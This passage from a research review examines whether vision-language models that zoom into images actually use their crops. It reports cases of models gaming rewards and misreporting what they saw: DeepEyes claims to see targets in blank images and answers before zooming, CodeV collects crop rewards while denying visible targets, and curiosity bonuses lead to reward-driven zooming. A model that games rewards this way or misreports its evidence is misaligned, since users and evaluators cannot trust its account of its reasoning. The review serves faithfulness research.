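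CodeV's crops improved more than its accuracy did. In the next table, "target" is the percentage of all questions for which the model answered correctly and at least one crop showed a target.

| Model | V* accuracy | V* target | 4K accuracy | 4K target | 8K accuracy | 8K target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 73.1 | 24.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 70.1 | 20.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
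| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 33.5 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

About 80% of CodeV's correct answers on V* had a crop containing a target. DeepEyes reached the same accuracy with far fewer such crops. On HR-Bench 8K, only 19% of CodeV's correct answers had one, yet its accuracy was 71.3%. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop in such crops to the difficulty of finding small objects in very large pictures. This explains the poor crops but doesn't explain how the models answered so many questions correctly without good ones.

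Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the training and audit judges, though different models, were used to check for nearly the same thing. A more serious problem is that Hou and colleagues did not audit the crops of the version trained with the answer reward alone, or of the version with only the cold start. So we don't know how much of the improvement came from the tool score and how much from the 333,000 examples of tool use in the cold start.

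### Altering what the tool returns

In an appendix, Hou and colleagues tested whether CodeV's responses depend on its crops. On V*, they masked every image the tool returned, replaced it with random noise, replaced it with a crop from elsewhere in the picture, or removed it. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of responses that changed across these four alterations.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Answer changed |
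|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3 | 0.0–0.5 | 4.7–5.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 16.8–39.7 | 2.6–18.3 | 1.0–4.2 |
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1 | 24.1–50.8 | 8.0–9.6 |

When given a blank crop, DeepEyes almost never selected a different one. CodeV often did, and its reasoning changed in most cases. This is good evidence that CodeV's reasoning responds to the crop, which measuring the crop's content could not show.

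Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV "genuinely relies on tool outputs". Its answers support this much less than its reasoning does, because more than 90% of the answers stayed the same. When the crop was useless, CodeV often reasoned from text alone or answered immediately, with the full photograph still in its context. The next section describes Liu and colleagues' experiment with replaced crops and a later audit of CodeV, which both test this dependence further.

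### Crops that are sufficient on their own

Liu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, must answer the question correctly from the crops and their coordinates, without seeing the rest of the photograph. A crop of the cart is enough for a question about its colour. The question about the cart and the bicycle requires both objects, whereas CodeV's judge would give full marks to a crop of the cart alone. The two objects may be in separate crops, since the coordinates show which is further left.

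The idea comes from the sufficient-component cause model in epidemiology, in which a cause is a set of conditions that together produce an outcome and of which none is superfluous. Liu and colleagues' version of "none is superfluous" is that the crops should be small. The reward is

R = r_acc + r_format + 0.5 · r_s · r_m

r_s is 1 if the other model answers correctly from the crops and 0 if it doesn't. r_m is the average number of visual tokens that the group's rollouts obtained through zooming, divided by the number that this rollout obtained. Liu and colleagues limit r_m to between 0 and 2.

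Suppose the group's average is 400 tokens.

| Crop | Sufficient | Size factor r_m | Added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | yes | 2 | 1.000 |
| 400 tokens | yes | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1,600 tokens | yes | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 200 tokens | no | 2 | 0 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, a tiny crop earns nothing unless it is sufficient. A sufficient crop of 100 tokens would have a factor of 4, but the limit reduces it to 2, so in this group the model gains nothing by shrinking its crops below 200 tokens. As crops get smaller during training, the average size falls, so the model continues to be rewarded for shrinking them until a smaller crop would cut off something the other model needs.

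The answer reward is still a separate term, so a model that crops the awning but answers "green" earns r_acc in full, and one that makes a small, sufficient crop of the cart but misreads it earns the last term in full. The reward doesn't depend on whether the trained model took its answer from the crop. It also adds compute, since a model with 72 billion parameters has to process the crops from every rollout.

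### Removing parts of the reward

Liu and colleagues trained four models from the same cold start with different rewards. They used data from Su and colleagues for the cold start and the DeepEyes questions for reinforcement learning. For evaluation, GPT-4o replaced Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge of sufficiency. It also judged relevance, meaning whether the crops support the model's answer, right or wrong. The table shows the results on V*. Crop area is the total area of all crops as a percentage of the image.

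| Reward | Sufficiency (%) | Relevance (%) | Crop area (%) | Zooms per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 28.8 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 1.43 |
| Curiosity bonus | 7.9 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 0.99 |
| Sufficiency without the size term | 58.1 | 25.7 | 199.2 | 2.00 |
| Sufficiency and size | 75.9 | 61.3 | 4.3 | 1.00 |

When Liu and colleagues removed the size term, the crops grew until the model was selecting nearly the whole photograph, twice. Such a crop contains all the evidence, but GPT-4o, the judge, could answer only 58.1% of the questions from it. Sufficiency therefore depends on what the judge can make out as well as on what the crop contains, and a tight crop scores better partly because it magnifies the target.

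With the curiosity bonus, sufficiency was 7.9%, compared with 28.8% for the model with no bonus. The model still zoomed about once per question, but almost always into a region that did not help, as one would expect if it zoomed to earn the bonus and found the answer elsewhere. Such a bonus doesn't always lead to low sufficiency, though. The published Pixel-Reasoner, which Su and colleagues trained with the same kind of bonus on their own data, reached 41.0%.

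A bonus is also not always necessary to keep a model zooming. Liu and colleagues' model, trained with only answer and format rewards, zoomed 1.43 times per question, while the corresponding models from Zheng and colleagues and from Su and colleagues stopped zooming. Liu and colleagues' model may have continued because 2,700 of its 2,840 cold-start examples used the tool. Its training was also fairly short, at 80 iterations, and it might have stopped zooming later.

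### Results on larger pictures

The next table compares the published models with Liu and colleagues' full version, over responses in which the model zoomed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | V* sufficiency | V* relevance | 4K sufficiency | 4K relevance | 8K sufficiency | 8K relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 59.4 | 50.0 | 44.1 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 24.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 41.0 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 21.9 |
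| Liu and colleagues' model | 75.9 | 61.3 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 44.7 | 29.3 |

Their model's crops were sufficient more often than the other models' on all three tests. Training on Su and colleagues' questions instead gave similar results, so the choice of training data does not explain the improvement.

The gains came mainly from questions about a single object. On HR-Bench questions that involve several targets, the crops were sufficient in 32.3% of cases on the 4K version and 24.2% on the 8K version, slightly less often than Pixel-Reasoner's. The size term may partly explain this, since a model trained to make small crops may leave out some of the targets. The version without the size term, whose crops covered the whole picture, reached 61.3% on these questions in the 4K test.

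Liu and colleagues also had people judge every response on V* and a sample from HR-Bench. GPT-4o agreed with them on whether the crops were sufficient 87 to 91% of the time, and people also ranked the new model first on all three tests. GPT-4o and people disagreed more about spatial questions on V*, where GPT-4o found the new model's crops sufficient 55.3% of the time and people only 38.2%. GPT-4o may have guessed some of these answers from the options, although it had been told to reply "I don't know" when the crops were not enough.

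The human judgements also cast doubt on Hou and colleagues' lowest figures. People judged DeepEyes's crops sufficient for about 26% of the sampled 8K questions, and a sufficient crop should almost always show a target. Yet Hou and colleagues counted only 6.7% of 8K questions as answered correctly with a target in the crop. The two groups ran DeepEyes separately, and the 26% includes questions that DeepEyes answered wrongly, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. GPT-4o probably missed many targets in Hou and colleagues' audit of the largest pictures.

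Even the new model often answered correctly without a sufficient crop. Among its V* responses that used zooming, 91.1% were correct but only 75.9% had sufficient crops, so at least 15% were correct without them. On HR-Bench 8K, the figure was at least 27%. In some of these cases, the model may have read a detail in the crop that GPT-4o could not. In the others, it must have used the full photograph or guessed.

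## Do models use the regions they zoom into?

Researchers have tested whether a model's answer depends on its crops by replacing the crops with other images and by taking the zoom tool away. The models they tested are all open and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o served only as editors and judges, so it is unclear how far the results apply to them.

### Replacing the crop or rewriting the text

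Liu and colleagues took responses in which a model had zoomed and altered either the text or the crops. The models were DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and their own, which they had rewarded for small crops that were sufficient to answer the question. To alter the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake that favoured a wrong option, for example by changing every mention of a green cart to a red one. To alter the crops, they used a program that randomly shifted and resized each box until it barely overlapped the original, then replaced the crop with the part of the picture inside the new box. They kept the rest of the response the same and had the model give a new final answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

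| Model | V*, text | V*, crop | 4K, text | 4K, crop | 8K, text | 8K, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −13.25 | −0.75 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | −4.51 | −0.14 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.80 | −3.66 | −17.80 | −0.63 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

Every text effect in the table is statistically significant (p < 0.005). Replacing the crops on V* had a significant effect only on Liu and colleagues' model (p = 0.016, compared with 0.69 for DeepEyes and 0.38 for Pixel-Reasoner). None of the overall crop effects on HR-Bench was significant, although Liu and colleagues' model lost about two points on questions about a single object, with p-values just under 0.05.

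The significant result on V* depends on very few questions. The test that Liu and colleagues used includes only answers that switch between right and wrong. Their published figures imply that seven of the model's 191 answers became wrong and none became right. When they used random noise instead of a misplaced crop, seven answers became wrong and one became right (p = 0.07). When they masked only the target inside the crop, or a random patch if the crop had missed the target, six became wrong and one became right (p = 0.125).

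Their model was also the most sensitive to altered text. On V*, its crop effect is about a fifth of its text effect, the same proportion as for Pixel-Reasoner. The reward may therefore have made the answer depend more on the whole response without making the crops more important relative to the text.

The text and crop effects are not quite comparable, because the altered text supports a wrong answer, while the replacement crop usually only lacks evidence for the right one. A crop showing the same cart painted red would be a closer match. Liu and colleagues also kept the text fixed when they changed the crop, so if the text already said that the cart was green, the model could repeat it. If the model had written that sentence after reading the colour from the original crop, the crop influenced the answer in a way the experiment could not detect.

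Accuracy is a coarse measure too. It stays the same when an answer changes from one wrong option to another, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. The 1.05-point drop for DeepEyes on V* seems to come from four answers that became wrong and two that became right. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted all switches between right and wrong, and their model's answers again switched more than the other models' when the crops were changed. On HR-Bench, some of its wrong answers to questions about several objects became right without the original crop, so its crops sometimes caused errors.

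### Does the model notice what the crop shows?

Another way to test a crop's influence is to check what the model writes right after receiving it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* counts a model as faithful if these statements agree with the crop. This check is narrower than testing what the answer depends on.

The researchers kept each V* response up to the first zoom, then replaced the image it returned with a crop centred on the target, a random crop without the target, or a plain grey or black image. A judge model decided whether the next piece of reasoning claimed that the target was visible. FaithTWI in the table is the researchers' own model, and all figures are percentages.

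| Model | Denies a visible target | Claims to see it in a random crop | Claims to see it in a black image | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 95.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| FaithTWI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 94.5 |

Recognition accuracy is measured on equal numbers of crops with and without the target, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. DeepEyes behaves this way, reporting the target as present in nearly every image, including black ones, so a user can learn almost nothing from its statements about its crops. Pixel-Reasoner did better with random crops than with black images, perhaps because the other objects in a random crop conflict with the claim that the target is present.

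CodeV made the opposite mistake, even though Hou and colleagues had rewarded it for crops that show the target. The judge that assigned this reward wasn't given CodeV's reasoning, so CodeV could crop the cart, conclude that it wasn't there, crop it again and still get the full reward for both crops. Hou and colleagues found that CodeV's reasoning usually changed when they altered its crops. CodeV's mistake makes that result less reassuring, because reasoning can change with the crop even if the model fails to recognise the target in it.

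The researchers also checked the models' statements about the first crops the models had chosen themselves. A crop counted as showing the target if it covered at least 90% of the labelled box, and as missing it if it covered less than 10%.

| Model | Denies a visible target | Claims to see an absent target | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | 94.1 | 73.9 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.8 | 91.9 | 54.6 |
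| CodeV | 84.1 | 10.7 | 31.6 |
| FaithTWI | 6.1 | 18.2 | 93.3 |

DeepEyes's 73.9% mostly reflects how often its crops happened to show the target. FaithTWI's 18.2% rate of false claims is uncertain because it is based on four false claims among only 22 crops that missed the target.

Four people labelled 672 of the responses without knowing which model had produced them. On the replaced images, they agreed with the judge model 95.6% of the time. They also recorded what each model did after a crop that missed the target. DeepEyes carried on as if the target were there in 90.9% of cases and Pixel-Reasoner in 85.3%, while FaithTWI zoomed again in 92.4%. CodeV zoomed again in 76.2%, but it also denies most visible targets, so its second attempts don't show that it had checked the first crop.

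### Answers that come before the crop

DeepEyes often gives an answer before it zooms in. On a V* question about the colour of a cart, it writes that the cart is green, chooses option D, and only then calls the zoom tool. According to the judge model, DeepEyes stated or clearly implied an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of V* questions, and its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases.

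The match between the answers before and after zooming is weak evidence by itself, because the two will also match whenever both are correct. But DeepEyes also outputs that the target is visible when given a black image, almost as often as when given the correct crop. Together, these results suggest that it usually zooms after reaching an answer.

Early answers don't explain the other models' errors. CodeV gave one on 8.2% of questions. Pixel-Reasoner gave one on 21.8%, about as often as FaithTWI (20.4%), but only FaithTWI reliably detects when a crop is wrong.

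### How the false claims grew during training

To find out when DeepEyes acquired this behavior, FaithTWI retrained it with the released code and tested it every ten steps. At the start, the model reported 24.6% of visible targets as absent and 51.7% of absent targets as present, for a recognition accuracy of about 62%. After 80 steps, it reported the target as present in every crop, and recognition accuracy had fallen to 50%. Over the same period, its V* accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, only 2.2 points below its accuracy with the tool.

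The researchers attribute this to the training questions becoming too easy. As the model learned to answer more of them from the full photograph, it could earn the outcome reward without reading the crop correctly.

This fits the timing, but a single training run cannot show that easy questions caused the change. DeepEyes could also receive its zooming bonus on questions it had already answered from the full photograph. When the researchers trained their own model on the DeepEyes questions without that bonus, the model almost stopped zooming within 13 steps. The bonus may therefore explain why DeepEyes kept zooming after it no longer needed to.

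### Training on questions that need the crop

FaithTWI's training changes the questions instead of scoring the crops. Before using a question, the researchers ask the current model to answer it several times from the full photograph alone, then several times from the photograph together with the correct crop. They keep the question only if

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the photograph alone ≥ δ

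where δ is a minimum gain. Suppose that early in training the model identifies the cart's colour in two of eight attempts from the photograph and in seven of eight with the crop. The gain is 5/8, or 63 points, so this is a useful training question. If the model later gets seven of eight right from the photograph alone, the crop can add at most 13 points, and the question drops out. A question also drops out if the model cannot answer it even with the correct crop.

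The correct crop is used only to choose questions. During reinforcement learning, the model receives the photograph and must decide whether and where to zoom. The reward does not score the location of its crops.

This method needs many questions with small targets and known evidence regions. The researchers used a segmentation model to find objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and a language model to write questions about them. They discarded questions that could refer to more than one object, had no clear answer, or were easy to guess without the picture. About 13,000 questions remained. In 7.5% of them, they had hidden the evidence, so the correct response was that the answer could not be determined. During training, the crop produced a large enough gain in about 23% of the checks, a share that stayed fairly steady.

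A model that always zooms can make this selection unreliable, because it gets little practice at answering directly and may seem worse at it than it could be. The researchers therefore added a reward for correct answers without zooming, which is almost the reverse of the DeepEyes bonus. It applies when at least six of a question's 12 rollouts are correct and at least three of those did not zoom. Each correct rollout without a zoom then earns an extra 0.2, for a total of 1.1, while each correct rollout with a zoom earns 0.9.

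Before any of this, the model was trained to imitate 1,000 supervised examples. Some showed a direct answer, others showed a zoom followed by an answer, and the rest showed a recovery from a misplaced crop or a search that ended without an answer. After every crop, the example reasoning described the contents and stated whether the target was fully visible, partly visible or absent.

### Which part of the training improved recognition?

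The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the method. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Denies a visible target | Claims to see an absent target | Recognition accuracy | V* accuracy | HR-Bench 8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 | 90.1 | 77.3 |
| No reward for direct answers | 9.8 | 4.9 | 92.6 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Neither that reward nor selection | 8.9 | 7.4 | 91.9 | 90.1 | 71.9 |
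| No unanswerable questions | 13.3 | 3.7 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 74.6 |
| No supervised stage | 0.0 | 96.3 | 51.9 | 88.0 | 73.3 |
| No selection | – | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Removing both the question selection and the reward for direct answers lowered recognition by only 2.6 points. Removing the supervised stage lowered it to 51.9%, and the model claimed to see absent targets almost as often as DeepEyes, even though it had trained on questions selected because the crop helped. If easy questions were the main cause of false claims, this version should have made far fewer of them.

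A possible reason is that a model whose crops are usually right can write "I can see it" every time and rarely lose a correct answer as a result. People judged that 91% of FaithTWI's first crops contained the target. Reinforcement learning therefore has little opportunity to teach the model to recognise a bad crop, whereas the supervised examples demonstrate this directly. FaithTWI is also instructed, in its standard prompt, to check whether each crop contains the detail it was looking for.

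According to the paper's abstract, the method improves faithfulness "without directly supervising the reasoning process". That is true of the reinforcement learning, but not of the supervised stage, which trains the model in almost exactly the behaviour the audit measures. The ablations also lack a recognition score for the model immediately after the supervised stage, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning improved recognition or only preserved it.

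Selection has a clearer effect on accuracy. Adding both selection and the reward for direct answers raised the HR-Bench 8K score from 71.9% to 77.3%. The two have to be used together, because with the reward alone, the model found so many questions it could answer directly that it had almost stopped zooming by step 24.

FaithTWI also benefits more from its tool than the older models do. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it. Before reinforcement learning, the tool had lowered its score from 68.8% to 62.4%. A version trained on the same data without the tool scored 70.6%, so FaithTWI probably didn't do worse without the tool just because it was used to having it. These results are better evidence that zooming helps than the recognition scores are. But the researchers didn't report how often replacing a crop changed FaithTWI's final answer, which would allow a direct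 comparison with Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The model scored 70.7% on HaloQuest, which tests for hallucination, meaning claims about things an image does not show. CodeV scored 62.2%. When the model was trained without unanswerable questions, its score fell to 31.7%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning when to decline to answer.

### Taking the tool away

Removing the tool makes little difference to the older models. In the same researchers' tests, it raised DeepEyes's V* accuracy from 81.8% to 83.8% and lowered CodeV's from 80.6% to 77.7%. Pixel-Reasoner lost 2.6 points on V* but gained about one point on HR-Bench 8K. (The text of the paper puts the zooming rate of all three models above 94%, but its table gives only 76% for Pixel-Reasoner on V* and 41% on HR-Bench 8K.)

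Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, looked more closely at two other models, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to crop images or do calculations. In one example, a model is asked what a glove is made of and writes code that only reloads the original photograph.

Guo and colleagues ran each model normally and with instructions to reason only in text. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason only in text, using questions from the DeepEyesV2 training data and reasoning whose tool steps had been rewritten as text. In another test, they let Thyme and DeepEyesV2 write code but deleted its output. The table shows percentage accuracy.

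| Model and condition | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | TreeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme, normal | 82.7 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 38.8 |
| Thyme, text only | 83.8 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 37.5 |
| Thyme, results deleted | 83.3 | 77.3 | 72.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepEyesV2, normal | 82.2 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 41.5 |
| DeepEyesV2, text only | 80.6 | 74.8 | 71.1 | 33.1 |
| DeepEyesV2, results deleted | 83.8 | 76.0 | 70.9 | 39.0 |
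| Separate text-only model | 83.3 | 77.3 | 72.5 | 42.2 |

DeepEyesV2 lost 8.4 points on TreeBench when it had to work only in text, the largest difference in the table. It recovered 5.9 of those points when it could write code but got nothing back, so most of the loss didn't come from missing crops. Telling the model not to use code may have disrupted its reasoning, or writing code may have helped by making the model describe where to look.

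For 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with its tools, at least one of the two text-only alternatives also found the right answer. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures somewhat overstate how unnecessary the tools were, because a success by either alternative counts, and on a question with four options, at least one of two blind guesses is right 44% of the time. Thyme also called a tool on only 255 of the high-resolution and TreeBench questions, compared with 2,195 for DeepEyesV2, so its tool had few chances to make a difference.

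Comparing each model with its own text-only mode, only on questions where it had called a tool, avoids both problems. Using the tool corrected 9.3% of DeepEyesV2's answers and changed 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The tools changed some answers, but they corrected about as many as they spoiled.

### What improves during training?

A model could become more accurate while learning to zoom because it zooms better, or because training on thousands of difficult pictures improves its visual perception in general. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a reward that depended only on the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was new to zooming, while Qwen3-VL-8B's developers had already trained it to zoom. To separate the two possible sources of improvement, the researchers tested 21 checkpoints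 of each model with and without the zoom tool.

At any checkpoint, the total change since the start of training is

change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

Ma and colleagues measured the tool's share of the change in accuracy during training. If accuracy rises by 20 points with the tool and by 14 without it, the tool's advantage grows by six points, so its share of the change is 6/20, or 0.30. They added up the sizes of these changes across training on six high-resolution benchmarks and found that the tool's share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

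Only the first number represents a benefit. The measure doesn't distinguish positive changes from negative ones, and the change for Qwen3-VL-8B was negative. That model improved faster without the tool than with it, so 0.22 is how much the tool's advantage shrank. The model benefited from zooming throughout. At the start, it averaged 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it.

Ma and colleagues also trained both models without any tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Training with the zoom tool therefore made almost no difference to how well the models answered without it.

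The tool's advantage at a given moment is the number of wrong answers that become right when the tool is available, minus the number of right answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. When the tool is available, the model might correct ten mistakes and lose five correct answers by zooming. It might also correct two mistakes and lose one correct answer without zooming, because the description of the tool has changed the model's instructions. The tool's advantage is then 10 − 5 + 2 − 1, or six points.

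During training, the number of correct answers that zooming made wrong fell steadily in both models. The number of wrong answers that zooming corrected levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and declined in Qwen3-VL-8B. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid errors caused by the tool more than they learned to use it well.

The decline in rescues is partly unavoidable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes unaided has fewer for the tool to correct, and the remaining ones are harder. Ma and colleagues checked this by looking at the questions each model had failed at the start. As training went on, the models correctly answered a growing share of these when they could zoom. They made little progress with zooming only on the questions they still couldn't answer unaided, so they may have become better at zooming than the overall trend suggests.

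When zooming did correct an answer, the model had often used the tool as a person might. Two doctoral students and Gemini-3-Pro reviewed all 269 such cases from the final models and agreed that this was true of 93.0% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 370 wrong answers that neither training nor the tool had corrected. The model hadn't zoomed in 271 of these cases. In a sample of 100 of those, the researchers thought it should have zoomed for 82 of them. In the 99 cases where it did zoom, it cropped the wrong place 52 times, and the target was still too hard to make out 10 times. In the other 37, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer, but the model still answered incorrectly.

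## What can an attention map reveal about an answer?

Even a crop that contains enough evidence shows only what the model received, not which part of it influenced the answer. An attention map might show that, and researchers can make one for any answer from an open model. If the map for the word "green" has almost no weight on the cart, the model may have got the colour from somewhere else. A consistency check uses this idea to flag suspicious answers.

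### Building a consistency check

To make a single map, a researcher chooses layers, heads and answer tokens, then averages the weights that each visual token receives. If aⱼ is that average for visual token j, the share of attention on the evidence is

share = (sum of aⱼ inside the evidence region) / (sum of aⱼ over the whole image)

The check flags an answer whose share is below a threshold. Suppose a box around the cart covers 4 of the 256 visual tokens. Attention spread evenly over the photograph would give a share of 1.6%, so an answer meets a 20% threshold only if attention is clearly concentrated on the cart.

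The choice of heads can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a layer has ten heads that all give the image the same total attention, and two of them usually attend to the object in question. The table shows the share of attention on the cart in two responses.

| Response | Two localising heads | Eight other heads | All ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 12.8% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 22.0% |

With all ten heads, the check flags A and passes B. With only the localising heads, it passes A and flags B.

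The result also depends on how heads are averaged, because they divide their attention differently between text and image. Suppose one head places 2% of its attention on the image and 90% of that on the cart, while another places 50% on the image and 2% of that on the cart. Adding up the two heads' weights before dividing, as in the formula above, gives the cart 5.4% of the image attention. Computing each head's share first and then averaging gives 46%.

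The choice of token matters just as much. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image declines as it writes out its reasoning. A model might read the cart's colour from the photograph, write "the cart is green", and later copy the word into its answer. The map for the final "green" could then show no attention to the cart, even though the answer depended on it.

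In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of layers matters. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who replaced the crops of zooming models.) They averaged the attention heads in each layer and compared each layer's map with the regions people had marked as evidence. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a random patch inside the marked region receives more attention than a random patch outside it, so chance is 50%.

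| Layers used | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 59.4 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| All | 68.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| Second half | 79.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| Best 10%, chosen with labelled examples | 85.2 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

For the larger Qwen model, an attention map from the first half of the layers locates the evidence barely better than chance, while one from the best layers locates it fairly well. About 100 labelled examples were enough to choose those layers, and a researcher has to choose them only once per model.

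### Attention sinks and localising heads

Part of the difficulty comes from attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the question. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied visual sinks, image patches that attract attention although they are irrelevant to the text.

Suppose a patch of blank sky is a sink that takes 40% of the attention on the image, while the cart gets 15%, so the check flags the answer. If the researcher removes the sink and recalculates, the cart's share is 15/60, or 25%, and the answer passes. If the sink lies inside the evidence region instead, the answer may pass whether or not the model used the evidence.

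Liu, Chen and colleagues clean their maps by removing isolated peaks. If a patch has more than ten times the attention of every neighbouring patch, they replace its value with the neighbours' average. This works on a lone sink in the sky, but it would also erase a cart small enough to fit inside one patch, which is the kind of target V* tests. Asking an unrelated question about the same photograph might be a safer control, since a sink should keep its attention while the cart should lose it.

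The other approach is to use only the heads that respond to the question. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), by the same group as the sink study, reports that a few heads are enough to locate the object a text describes. A map from these heads avoids the dilution in the ten-head example. It shows that the model has located the cart, but the answer may still depend mostly on other heads.

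### Is attention an explanation?

Even a clean map can mislead, because a token can receive a large weight but add little to the answer if it holds no useful information. Information also moves between tokens in earlier layers. By the time the model writes "green", the token for "cart" in the question may already carry the colour, so the model can read it from that token without attending to the photograph again.

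Researchers first debated this question for text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. When they searched for very different weights that would leave the model's prediction almost unchanged, they often found them. They argued that attention weights do not explain an answer if the model can give the same answer while attending to quite different words.

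Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search for alternative weights had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so it could find combinations the model would never produce. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not disprove the first. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones in their tests.

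Their reply makes it reasonable to treat an attention map as a clue. A consistency check relies on a stronger assumption, that low attention on the cart suggests the answer didn't depend on it. Testing that assumption requires an intervention.

Serrano and Smith ran a test of this kind on text models by removing words in order of importance until the decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that attention combined with its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. This fits HINT's result that gradients tracked the effect of masking a box much better than attention weights did.

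Attention weights also have no sign, so a map doesn't show whether a region supports an answer or counts against it. If the model attends to both the green cart and a red awning, both appear as bright spots, even though the awning may make the model more likely to answer "red". Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, found many cases in VQA models, including UpDn, where highly attended regions counted against the answer. Removing the most-attended tenth of the image regions often made the model more confident in its original answer. Among nine explanation methods, raw attention was one of the worst at separating supporting regions from opposing ones, and combining it with gradients helped considerably.

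### When nobody has marked the evidence

The check needs an evidence region to compare with the attention map, and a user's photograph doesn't come with one as a benchmark image does. Every substitute has a drawback. A second model could mark the cart, but a low share of attention inside its box might mean only that it boxed the wrong thing. The original model's own box is easier to get, but if that model boxes the awning and attends to it, the two will agree perfectly even though both are on the wrong object.

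Some researchers therefore ask only whether attention is concentrated, on the theory that a model with a clear target is more reliable than one whose attention is scattered. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, then computed its entropy,

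H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the image's attention on patch j. Entropy is 0 if one patch receives everything and 5.55 if attention is spread evenly over 256 patches. If four patches share the attention equally it is 1.39, whether those patches show the cart or the awning. They also counted how many separate clusters the strongest attention formed.

Neither measure predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for entropy. The confidence intervals rule out correlations beyond about 0.05 in either direction.

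This may be partly because the best amount of focus depends on the question. One model's attention was scattered for about 22% of its correct answers, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Two-thirds of the 3,090 questions were about counting or spatial relations, where the evidence is often in several places. In one example, the attention formed three clusters on a picture of three baseball players, as one would want, but the model answered "four".

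The result concerns how sharp the attention is, and doesn't show whether attention in the right place predicts a correct answer. Mann and colleagues say they are testing the belief that attention concentrated on the relevant region makes an answer more trustworthy, but neither of their measures, entropy and the number of clusters, depends on where that region is. Averaging all the heads may also have hidden the signal from the few that localise. When they selected the heads that contributed most to the output, the attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

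A further test trained a small neural network to predict which answers were correct, using the complete attention maps from all 32 layers of one of the models, LLaVA-1.5. The network reached an AUROC of 0.725, meaning it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness that sharpness alone does not capture. The network did not receive the location of the evidence, so it could not perform a consistency check either.

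A similar classifier that used the model's hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next, reached 0.956 at the best layer. That makes it a much better signal for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust, but it doesn't show which part of the image an answer came from.

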